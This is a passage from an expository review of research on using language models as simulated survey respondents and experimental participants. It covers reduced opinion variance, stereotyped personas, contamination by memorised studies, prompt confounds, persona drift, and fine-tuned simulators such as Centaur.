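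If it can, they measure exaggeration. They generate text from the persona with no topic, find the words that distinguish it from the unspecified person's answers, and use them to build a scale running from topic to persona. The score is

$$\frac{s - a}{b - a}$$

where $s$ is the position of the persona's answers on the topic, $a$ is the position of the unspecified person's answers, and $b$ is the position of the persona's text with no topic. With $a = -0.2$, $b = 0.6$ and $s = 0.4$, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The answers are then three quarters of the way from a response about the topic to a generic self-description.

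GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it simulated political groups and marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. For example, its non-binary personas wrote mainly about identity when the topic was computers and electronics. A broad topic probably gives the model less to write about, so it writes about the persona instead. The method needs no human answers, so it can check simulations on new topics. But without human answers, it can't show whether real members of the group would also have mentioned their identity.

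Anthis and colleagues suggest that a bare label has this effect because "You are a 40-year-old Hispanic man" resembles the opening of an article about ethnicity more than something a survey respondent would say. Post-training may add to the problem by teaching the model to guess what a typical user with that description would like to read.

So far, adding details beyond the label has not made simulated people vary as much as real people, though it should help if the label is the problem. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) described World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries in about 60 words each, including their religion, trust in others and attitude to tradition. The answers from ten post-trained models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4, had only 58 to 87 percent of the standard deviation of the human answers. Ziaei always took the model's most likely answer,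 which would narrow the spread with any model.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, gave GPT-4.1 much more information, with 258 earlier answers from each of 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area. On 22 questions from the next year's survey, the simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, versus 0.10 for people, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, 85 percent of simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16 percent of real ones. The simulation was good at predicting which questions would divide city from county residents, and in which direction, but much less reliable about the size of group differences.

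Country, like race or gender, can be the dominant trait. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) concluded from the European Social Survey that simulated answers reflected assumptions about a respondent's country more than the respondent's own attitudes.

### Base models vary more than assistants

Stereotypes explain why the groups are in the wrong place, but not why their members agree so much. Wang and colleagues blame the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, because it rewards likely words. That explanation is doubtful, because this stage penalises overconfidence. If 70 percent of writers say yes and the model gives yes a probability of $q$, the average penalty is

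$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

The penalty is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. At $q = 0.95$ it is 0.93. This kind of training should therefore preserve disagreement in the text, although it can't add views that nobody wrote down.

Post-training better explains why simulated people are too alike. Ziaei tested Llama 3.1 70B before post-training and after each of the three stages that turned it into the assistant Tulu 3. The standard deviation of the base model's answers was 1.22 times the human figure. After the first stage, which trains the model on example replies, it was 0.59 times. Accuracy on individual answers rose by less than one percentage point, and the later stages restored almost none of the spread.

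The loss was also uneven across countries. The base model's spread was about the same for five rich Western countries as for the other seven, including Nigeria, Kenya and Bangladesh. After the first stage, the ratio was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. Some of the lost variety consists of views that developers don't want an assistant to express. On the survey question of whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-4o answered "never" for every respondent. Real Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

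*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models played members of groups such as Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes, and answered 59 of Pew's questions about the economy in their own words. Another model then matched each reply to one of four answer options.

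| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between groups (people = 1) | 0.66 to 0.70 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Distance from human answers, in answer steps | 0.42 to 0.46 | 0.57 to 0.70 |

Two of the three post-trained models did worse than an even spread of answers over the four options, which would have given a distance of 0.58. Their replies also shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases with one another as the base models' replies did.

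The prompts may account for part of the difference. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had just said "I am a Democrat", while the post-trained models had to write the response that a person with that attribute would give, and that wording encourages a typical answer.

A much larger comparison seems to favour post-training. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers, including surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, post-trained versions generally did better than base versions. But Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained models to state what percentage of people would choose each option, so those models never played individual participants.

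Even then, post-training helped only when people mostly agreed. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, it raised scores by up to 40 points out of 100 on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and disappeared at about the level of a 75 to 25 split on a yes-or-no question. When people disagreed more than that, the base versions did better.

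Switching to a base model can therefore restore variety, but it introduces other errors. Ziaei's base model varied too much. Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models made the groups too similar, and 13 to 21 percent of their free-text replies were unusable. Developers rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't check whether the same pattern holds in those models.

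### Asking for a sentence instead of a number

Some of the narrowness may come from asking a model for a numerical rating. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) simulated 57 consumer surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. Most real ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. When asked for a number, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually gave 3 and almost never gave 1 or 5.

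The team then let each simulated consumer reply in words. A second program compared the reply with five reference statements, one for each rating, and used the similarities to split the reply among the ratings. Suppose the similarities of "I'd probably buy it" to the five statements are 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.65. The program subtracts the lowest from all five and rescales the results to total 100 percent, so this reply counts as 10 percent of a 2, 24 percent of a 3, 36 percent of a 4 and 30 percent of a 5.

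With GPT-4o, similarity to the human distribution rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between the simulated and human product rankings also rose, from 80 to 90 percent of the correlation between two random halves of the human sample.

This corrects the distribution of ratings, but it doesn't show that the simulated consumers differ from one another. If all of them wrote "I'd probably buy it", the panel would appear to have a range of opinions, because the program spreads every reply over several ratings. Free text alone doesn't produce variety either. The post-trained models used by Wang and colleagues and by Grief-Albert and colleagues answered in free text and still repeated themselves.

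The products' simulated average ratings were also much further apart than the real ones, which were all close to 4, because the models marked unattractive products down more than people did. When the researchers removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompts, the distribution became even more realistic, at 0.91, but the correlation in product rankings fell from 92 to 50 percent of the human level. A realistic spread is therefore weak evidence that the model is responding to the product. The method reproduced differences by gender and region less accurately than those by age and income.

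Everyone on the team worked for the consultancy PyMC Labs or for Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal care products. Both companies could profit if simulated consumers replaced paid panels. The team also adjusted the reference statements by hand using the same 57 surveys it tested them on, so the method may do worse on new surveys. All the results concern what people said they would buy, not what they bought.

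### Temperature and stated percentages

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but it does little when a model is nearly certain. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 98 percent when 70 percent of real people say yes. A temperature of 1.5 lowers that only to 93 percent, and reaching 70 percent would take a temperature of about 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was already writing nonsense at 1.4. At that temperature, its answers contained as many different phrases as people's but still covered a narrower range of meanings.

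Later tests had similar results. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran their post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5, but the repetition remained. Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 for two models with extra training on survey answers, and the larger model's spread went from 50 to 51 percent of the human level. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated each of 2,012 Singaporeans 30 times with GPT-5.4 at a temperature of 1. The averages were moderately accurate, but opinions varied too little and clustered in ways that bore little resemblance to the human pattern. Extra randomness can't fix the clustering because it doesn't make the right opinions occur together in the same person.

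Asking a post-trained model for percentages works better. For the larger Olmo model, this reduced the average distance to Pew's human answers from 0.64 to 0.35 of an answer step. Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only this way, reached 0.27.

A researcher can also draw individual answers from the stated percentages. When Ziaei did this with GPT-4o, the answers to the question about wife-beating became varied again, but accuracy fell by 12 points. Some loss is unavoidable. If 70 percent of people give one answer and 30 percent give another, a simulation that always gives the more common answer is right 70 percent of the time, while one that draws answers in the correct proportions is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Scoring simulations by exact matches therefore rewards them for being too uniform.

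The percentages a model states for a group can still be wrong. Hu and colleagues checked five leading models on questions that strongly divide groups, and all five did worse for specific groups than for the whole population. Scores fell by an average of 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political groups and 9.9 for groups defined by how religious their members were.

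## Could a result come from memory or from the wording of the prompt?

A simulation can match human results without predicting how people respond. The model's training data may have included a description of the study, or a change to the prompt may have altered more than the researcher intended. A researcher who tries enough models and settings will also find some that match by chance.

### Reciting a famous experiment

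In an experiment on conformity, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Before they answered, several others in the room, all secretly working with Asch, gave the same wrong answer. About a third of participants then gave that answer too. Textbooks describe the procedure and the result, so a language model could reproduce the result from memory. Researchers call this problem contamination, meaning that the training data contains the study or its findings.

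In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated the experiment with three open-weight models and five scripted group members who gave wrong answers. When the prompt presented the exercise as a routine group task, the models almost never followed the group. When the prompt described it as a replication of Asch's conformity experiment, two Llama models still didn't, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did so 83 percent of the time. In some replies, it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer. The rate fell to 39 percent when invented symbols replaced the lines.

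The fall suggests that part of the 83 percent came from memory of Asch's version, although the word "conformity" may also have worked as an instruction. Neither prompt produced a good simulation, because real people do conform, but much less than 83 percent of the time. A model trained on descriptions of a study doesn't necessarily reproduce its result. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 12 classic studies, and the simulated results matched the human ones only partly and inconsistently on which effects existed.

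Researchers can check for contamination by writing new materials, as Aher and colleagues did when they replaced Milgram's shocks with submersion in water. This rules out word-for-word copying, but a model can also pick up the same knowledge from many different texts. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of contamination in knowledge tests, concludes that only truly new material, not paraphrasing, solves this problem.

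Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised a similar objection to a simulation in which groups of language models settled on shared conventions. They argued that the models might have recognised a coordination game and reproduced its known outcome. The researchers who ran the simulation answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that contamination alone couldn't explain what they had observed. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed out that people can be contaminated too, since economics students, for example, are more likely to reach the outcome theory predicts in coordination games.

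Researchers can rule out memorised results by inventing games that no model has seen. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, created 883,320 new games and compared simulated play with people's first moves in a random sample of 1,500 of them. Simulated players built with human data from a few related games predicted those moves better than standard game theory or models without that data.

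New materials can also change the task. Bose tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities, but the model relied on it almost completely for invented ones. This difference is weak evidence about whether the model remembered anchoring experiments, because it knew something about the real quantities, whereas the number was its only clue about the invented ones. People would probably also rely more on the number for invented quantities. A new version of an experiment therefore needs new human participants, since the old human result may no longer be the right comparison.

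Another check uses only studies published after the model's training data ends. GPT-4's predictions of American survey experiments stayed accurate on this check. However, *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) cautions that a stated cutoff date does not show exactly which documents were in the training data. Results may also circulate before publication. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), which tests whether models can identify who wrote a paper, removed papers that had appeared earlier on one preprint server. This filter could miss versions on other servers or personal web pages, although a manual check of 200 papers suggested that such cases made little difference in that study. Each new model also requires newer studies, because a study published after GPT-4's training data ends may be in the training data of GPT-6 Astra.

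A researcher can also ask the model what it knows about a study. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system that proposes research ideas, asked five models about ten recent papers each, and none recognised any of them. The paper notes that this check can't detect memories of the method or of paraphrased content. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) uses a stricter test. The model receives a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and must state the effect size. If its answer is within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure, the paper counts as possibly contaminated.

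A model that forecasts well would fail this test even if it remembered none of the results. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations on economics results it could not have seen, so the test would flag nearly half of those forecasts.

The best protection is to use new materials and to save the simulated results before any human has taken part. Because the human results don't exist yet, they can't be in the training data.

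### How a higher price changes the shop

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the price of a bottle of juice affects sales, and writes two prompts about a customer that are identical except that the juice is $2 in one and $4 in the other. Gui and Toubia (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that changing the price in the prompt also changes other details of the simulated situation, because the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out.

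The test used 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the usual price. GPT-4o-mini filled in blanks about the situation, such as what the customer had paid for the product last time. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a higher past price, a higher price for a competing product, and more days before the product expired. These things often go together in real shops, but an experiment on price is supposed to hold the other three constant.

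This distorts the result. In an invented example, half the shops in a town are cheap and half are expensive, and customers are more willing to pay $4 for a juice in shops where the rival juice also costs $4.

| | Juice at $2 | Juice at $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy in a cheap shop | 60% | 20% |
| Customers who buy in an expensive shop | 90% | 50% |
| Average over all shops | 75% | 35% |
| Average if the model guesses the shop from the price | 66% | 44% |

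In the last row, the model assumes an 80 percent chance that the shop is cheap when the juice costs $2, and an 80 percent chance that it is expensive when the juice costs $4. The higher price actually lowers sales by 40 points, but the simulation shows a drop of only 22, even though the model predicts sales correctly for each kind of shop.

If $z$ is the type of shop, the researcher wants

$$P(\text{buy} \mid do(\text{price})) = \sum_z P(\text{buy} \mid \text{price}, z)\, P(z)$$

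where "do" means that somebody sets the price from outside. The prompt invites the model to calculate

$$P(\text{buy} \mid \text{price}) = \sum_z P(\text{buy} \mid \text{price}, z)\, P(z \mid \text{price})$$

The only difference is the last term, in which the mix of shops depends on the price.

Choosing the price at random doesn't prevent this. In a human experiment, the shoppers and their circumstances exist before the random draw, so the draw can't change them. In a simulation, the model makes up the circumstances after it receives the price. A random number generator may have picked $4, but the prompt contains only the price. Gui and Toubia call such a prompt ambiguous because it fits two questions: what customers would do if somebody set the price at $4, and what they do where the price happens to be $4. The answers differ, so even a perfect model can't answer both correctly from the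 same prompt.

When about 1,000 Americans were asked whether they would buy the 40 products, fewer said yes at higher prices. GPT-4o-mini's simulated customers bought more as the price first rose, and bought less only as it rose further. This pattern remained when Gui and Toubia left out the products that cost nothing.

Giving the simulated customers demographic details made the curve more realistic but didn't fix it. When details about the shop included the price of a rival cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival, and never otherwise. Real shoppers are often less attentive. Stating the rival's price stopped the model from guessing it, but gave that price far too much influence on the customers' choices. In another test, Gui and Toubia expanded the personas from 14 details to 30, one group at a time. The predictions improved at first and then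 got worse.

They recommend describing the experiment instead. In their revised prompt, they explain that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees one price and doesn't know about the draw. This reduced the error for every model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1 and more than 60 percent depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the share of customers who buy fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very poor. A program that always answered "50 percent" would be off by at most 50 points, so it would have done better than GPT-4o-mini did with the original prompt.

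The comparison is also confounded by a change of role. The original prompt described the model as a customer, while the revised one described it as an expert in predicting customers' behavior. Some of the improvement may come from the new role, and the revised prompt's output is closer to a forecast than to a simulated participant's decision.

Describing the design can also lead the model to answer from memory. Psychologists hide an experiment's purpose because participants who guess it may behave differently, and *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns that language models can also recognise a test and adapt to it. In Bose's experiment, naming the study alone raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity from 0 to 83 percent. The risk is probably small for the price of juice, which has no textbook answer, and much larger for a famous experiment. In either case, a researcher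 can use Gui and Toubia's blanks as a simple check. If the model fills them in differently in the two conditions, the simulated effect isn't due to the treatment alone.

### From "shame" to "shave"

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the ratings matched only because the scenarios resembled the training text. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words, or even a single letter, in each. They then had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both.

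| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in → an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |

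The rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average. It moved the models' ratings by 0.42 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on human answers from psychology experiments. Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

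Schröder and colleagues argue that this happens because language models generalise to text that looks similar, which may not have a similar meaning. The evidence is strongest for the two GPT models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. The correlations for Llama and Centaur were 0.80 and 0.83, and neither differed significantly from the human correlation after a correction for multiple tests. But a separate analysis found that both models responded to the changes differently from people.

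Dillion returned to the question with a new team, and they object in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that many of the reworded scenarios make little sense. In one, somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People found these scenarios more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them, so the average human rating is a less reliable target.

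In Dillion and colleagues' own analysis, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. The gap fell to 0.63 when they adjusted for confusion, and to 0.44 when they also adjusted for disagreement. The last figure is not statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as the original. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement may also reflect a moral question that is hard for people and models alike.

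They then wrote 72 clearer rewordings and collected ratings from 727 Americans. Four models, including GPT-5, correlated with people at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new scenarios and 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals. The average error was not significantly larger on the new ones.

This is good evidence that models can judge unfamiliar scenarios, but it doesn't fully answer Schröder and colleagues. Their theory predicts failure when the meaning changes but nearly all the text stays the same. Dillion and colleagues changed the wording and the meaning together, which gave the models more information. The scenarios about traps for rats and rightfully convicted prisoners also aren't confusing, yet GPT-4o-mini still failed to reproduce the change in people's judgement.

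Models do respond to some changes in a moral scenario. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which tested 22 models, most became more willing to break a rule when the researchers varied the consequences, emotions or relationships involved. A better test of simulation would show both people and models scenarios with two kinds of small edit. The simulated ratings should move as far as people's do when an edit reverses the meaning, and barely move when it only rephrases the sentence. A model could help screen out nonsensical scenarios first, since GPT-5's predictions of which scenarios would confuse people correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings.

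### One sample, 252 versions

Anyone who builds a silicon sample has to choose a model, its settings, what to include in the persona and how to present the questions. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices matter by simulating the same 85 people in 252 ways. The versions combined nine models with several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of dividing the questions among prompts.

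The real people had completed two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and one about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26 for the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulated samples. A psychologist could therefore have reported a strong positive relationship, a negative one or none at all, and defended the method each time.

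The most accurate version used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the correlation to 0.00, and raising it to 1.5 gave −0.18. Some of this variation is chance, but a correlation based on 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1, which is far too small to explain the full range. The human figure is uncertain for the same reason. When Cummins split the real people into random halves, one half predicted the other's correlation about as badly as the typical simulation did.

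The versions that were best at ranking people by their belief in a just world tended to be worse at estimating the correlation between the two questionnaires.

Cummins then repeated Argyle and colleagues' test, in which GPT-3 predicted each survey answer from the others. He tried 66 new versions of the test on 500 of the same survey's respondents, and 53 produced enough usable answers to analyse. Across these versions, the correlation between the simulated and human associations between answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for GPT-3's original answers. The best version used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5, but a similar setup had done worse than most on the two questionnaires. Newer models had no clear advantage in either study.

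Researchers therefore can't just copy the settings that worked in another paper. Cummins recommends that they state in advance what the sample is for and how they will judge it, and report results for all the reasonable versions. If human data are available, researchers can choose a version on one part and test it on the rest. This requires data from many people. With half of the 85 people, the best version estimated the correlation at 0.169 when the true value was 0.165, but in the other half it estimated −0.02 when the true value was 0.36. With the 500 survey respondents, the best version's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

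The order of the answer options can also change the result. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a guide for market researchers, includes response order among the small details that can bias a silicon sample. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which the order and format of the options changed simulated behaviour.

Suppose 55 percent of simulated residents would support closing Main Street, but the model adds 10 points to whichever answer comes first. Support is then 65 percent when "yes" comes first and 45 percent when "no" does, so the order decides which side has a majority. Using each order for half of the sample brings the average back to 55. This works only if the bias is equally strong in both directions, so the results for each order are worth reporting separately. Answer order can affect real respondents too, and a simulation should reproduce that effect if the human survey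 used a fixed order. The problem may be shrinking, since Dillion and colleagues cite tests in which larger models were generally less sensitive to wording and format.

### Losing the persona in a long conversation

As Shanahan and colleagues warned, a long conversation can override the persona, which researchers call persona drift. One explanation is that the persona's description becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows, so it influences the next reply less. Post-training may add to the drift by favouring agreeable, socially expected answers.

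Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, studied this in 1,200 conversations in which a simulated student with ADHD told a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or one of two open-weight models played the student. Each conversation had 28 turns. After every four turns, all four models rated the student's symptoms on a standard ADHD scale without access to the persona.

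Repeating the whole persona three times during the conversation, or whenever the ratings had drifted too far, reduced the rate of drift by 35 to 38 percent. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22 to 27 percent. Having another model write specific corrections reduced it the most, by 87 percent, but did not stop it completely. However, that model received the same ratings that the researchers used to measure drift, so its corrections were aimed at those ratings.

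The ratings measure whether the simulated student stayed the same, not whether it resembled a real student with ADHD. Real people also behave differently as a conversation goes on. But in any experiment that takes measurements before and after a long conversation, drift can look like an effect of what was said. A control group that talks for just as long about something neutral would help separate the two.

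### Repeatable results that don't match people

Some researchers also have the model write the personas. This is convenient when no survey data exist, but the model then decides what kinds of people are in the sample as well as how they answer. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes how Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested one such method. The model first wrote a varied set of personas and then expanded them into a larger sample. The researchers compared this method with generating all the respondents from a single prompt and with adding respondents one at a time.

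One study ran the same 123-variable survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini produced 21 synthetic data sets, and a new group of people answered the survey each week. On a measure of week-to-week consistency, the single prompt scored 0.59, the one-after-another method 0.75 and the model-written personas 0.86. The human samples scored 0.87.

The model-written personas were therefore almost as repeatable as real samples. But average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 for nearly all the synthetic data sets, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than repeatability. Rerunning a simulation can reveal random variation between runs, but not an error that every run shares, such as consistently overstating how much people like meat substitutes.

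Answers about demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from week to week, but opinions of particular products were much less stable, and so were relationships between variables. A company that reran only the broad questions would therefore overestimate how stable its other results were.

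## Does training on human answers make a better simulator?

Changing the prompt or the temperature leaves the network as it was. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, by continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples. To build a simulator, researchers use records of what real people answered. Each example contains a person's details, the material that person read, the question and the answer $a$. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty

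$$-\ln p(a \mid \text{person, material, question})$$

A model gets a penalty of 0.22 if it gave the person's real answer a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave that answer a probability of 0.1. As in a base model's training, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people give each answer, including wrong answers. The post-training that produces an assistant discourages wrong answers, however common they are.

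### Learning from 210 experiments

SocSci210, a 2025 data set, applies this idea to social science. It contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. To build it, an AI agent went through the public files of 321 studies and wrote code to link each answer to the participant's details and the text that person had seen. The agent succeeded with 210 studies and failed with the other 111.

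The SocSci210 team fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 170 of the experiments and tested it on the other 40. They measured the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers, where lower is better. They also measured the accuracy of individual answers, defined as 100 minus the average error as a percentage of the scale.

| | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9 |
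| Fine-tuned on people's answers | 0.151 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuned on pairs of answers | 0.181 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o with five people's answers to a similar question | 0.161 | 73.2 |
| Random guessing | 0.203 | 61.2 |

The team describes the fine-tuned model as 26 percent more aligned with people than the original. This figure is the reduction in distance, (0.205 − 0.151)/0.205, and does not measure how many answers were right. It also makes the result look a little better than it is, because the original model was no closer to people than random guessing. Compared with GPT-4o given five examples, the reduction is only 6 percent. But the team puts the best achievable distance at 0.125, so fine-tuning closed about two thirds of the gap between the original model and that limit.

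Accuracy fell because the fine-tuned model's answers were more varied, while GPT-4o's stayed near the middle of the scale, where answers score better on this measure. In a similar comparison, the standard deviation of a fine-tuned Llama model's answers was 0.195, close to the 0.192 for human answers, while GPT-4o's was 0.154.

The third model in the table was trained on pairs of answers from people with contrasting demographic details, to prefer the answer given by the person in the prompt. This produced the highest accuracy but a smaller improvement in distance, so the choice of training method depends on whether a researcher wants to predict individuals or groups.

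The gains were much larger when the model had been trained on part of the same study. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three quarters of the conditions in each experiment and tested it on the rest, where its distance fell by 71 percent, from 0.219 to 0.063. For new questions in a study used in training, the distance fell by 49 percent.

This test is easier than it sounds because conditions within an experiment often produce similar answers. A model can come close to the human answers by repeating what it learned from the other conditions, and still miss the treatment effect entirely.

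### Ten million choices

Centaur, the fine-tuned Llama model that reacted too weakly to the reworded moral scenarios, was trained on data from psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, covers more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Each example is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and often what they won. In one game, the player decides which trees to plant in two gardens and learns from the points which kinds grow well in each.

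Centaur's rivals were cognitive models, which are small mathematical theories of particular tasks. A typical one for choosing between slot machines updates the player's estimate $V$ of a machine's value after each reward $r$:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

If a player expects 40 points, receives 60 and has a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.3, the new estimate is 46. The theory predicts that the player will usually choose the machine with the highest estimate.

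Centaur trained on data from 90 percent of the participants. It predicted the other 10 percent's choices better than the cognitive models did in nearly every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure, and in some entirely new domains. In a test based on four economic games, it predicted 64 percent of people's moves but only 35 percent of those of artificial players with matched statistics, so it had learned something specific to people.

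Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating the whole session, because the model is given the person's earlier choices. If Carla has pressed the left key nine times in a row, "left" is a good guess for the tenth. A Turing experiment starts with no choices, and the model bases each new choice on the ones it has already simulated. Musslick (2025) warns that a model can be good at predicting the next choice and still produce implausible behaviour when it simulates a session on its own.

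Centaur's developers let it act alone in several experiments and found its behaviour human-like. But O'Grady (2025) reports criticism that it could recall far more digits and react far faster than people can. So a model trained on human answers can still fail to reproduce human limitations.

### Did Centaur learn the tasks?

Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur's advantage comes largely from patterns in people's past choices. People often repeat a choice or alternate between two, and a model could use these patterns to predict choices without understanding the experiment.

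Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks it had predicted best. In separate tests, they removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer J, or removed everything except the keys the person had pressed. Centaur predicted people's choices less well in all three cases, but it beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when only the key presses remained.

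The test with false instructions is weaker evidence than it looks. The transcript showed people pressing other keys, so ignoring an order they were plainly not following would help a model trained to predict their behaviour. The success with key presses alone is harder to explain away. On those two tasks, habits in the sequence of keys predicted people's choices better than the best psychological theory did, so beating the theory is poor evidence that Centaur understood the task.

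Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained their own models on Psych-101 and used eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 27 experiments. For an experiment with $k$ possible answers, they calculated how much of a model's advantage over random guessing survived when they removed part of the transcript:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}}$$

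$L$ is the average penalty defined at the start of this section, and $\ln k$ is the penalty for guessing evenly among $k$ keys. With two keys, $\ln 2 = 0.693$. If the penalty is 0.50 with the full transcript and 0.53 without the instructions, $R$ = 0.163/0.193, so the model keeps about 84 percent of its advantage over even guessing when the instructions are removed.

| What the model could read | Advantage kept |
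|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Vague phrases such as "a shape" in place of what the person saw and won | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

The last two rows also included a minimal statement of the allowed answers. So past choices were not enough on average, although Xie and Zhu's result held for two of the tasks they had examined. The small effect of removing instructions agrees with Liu and Ding. A model can often infer the rules from what happens in the session.

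The negative figures probably exaggerate how much the models relied on the missing details. A model that only lacked information could assign equal probability to every answer and score zero. To score below zero, it has to assign high probability to wrong answers, perhaps because the altered transcripts were unlike anything in its training data.

In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, the order carried no information, and shuffling hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. Shuffling did change their predictions in a task where each offer of money depended on the previous answer. A model using the same simple trick in every task should not have behaved so differently.

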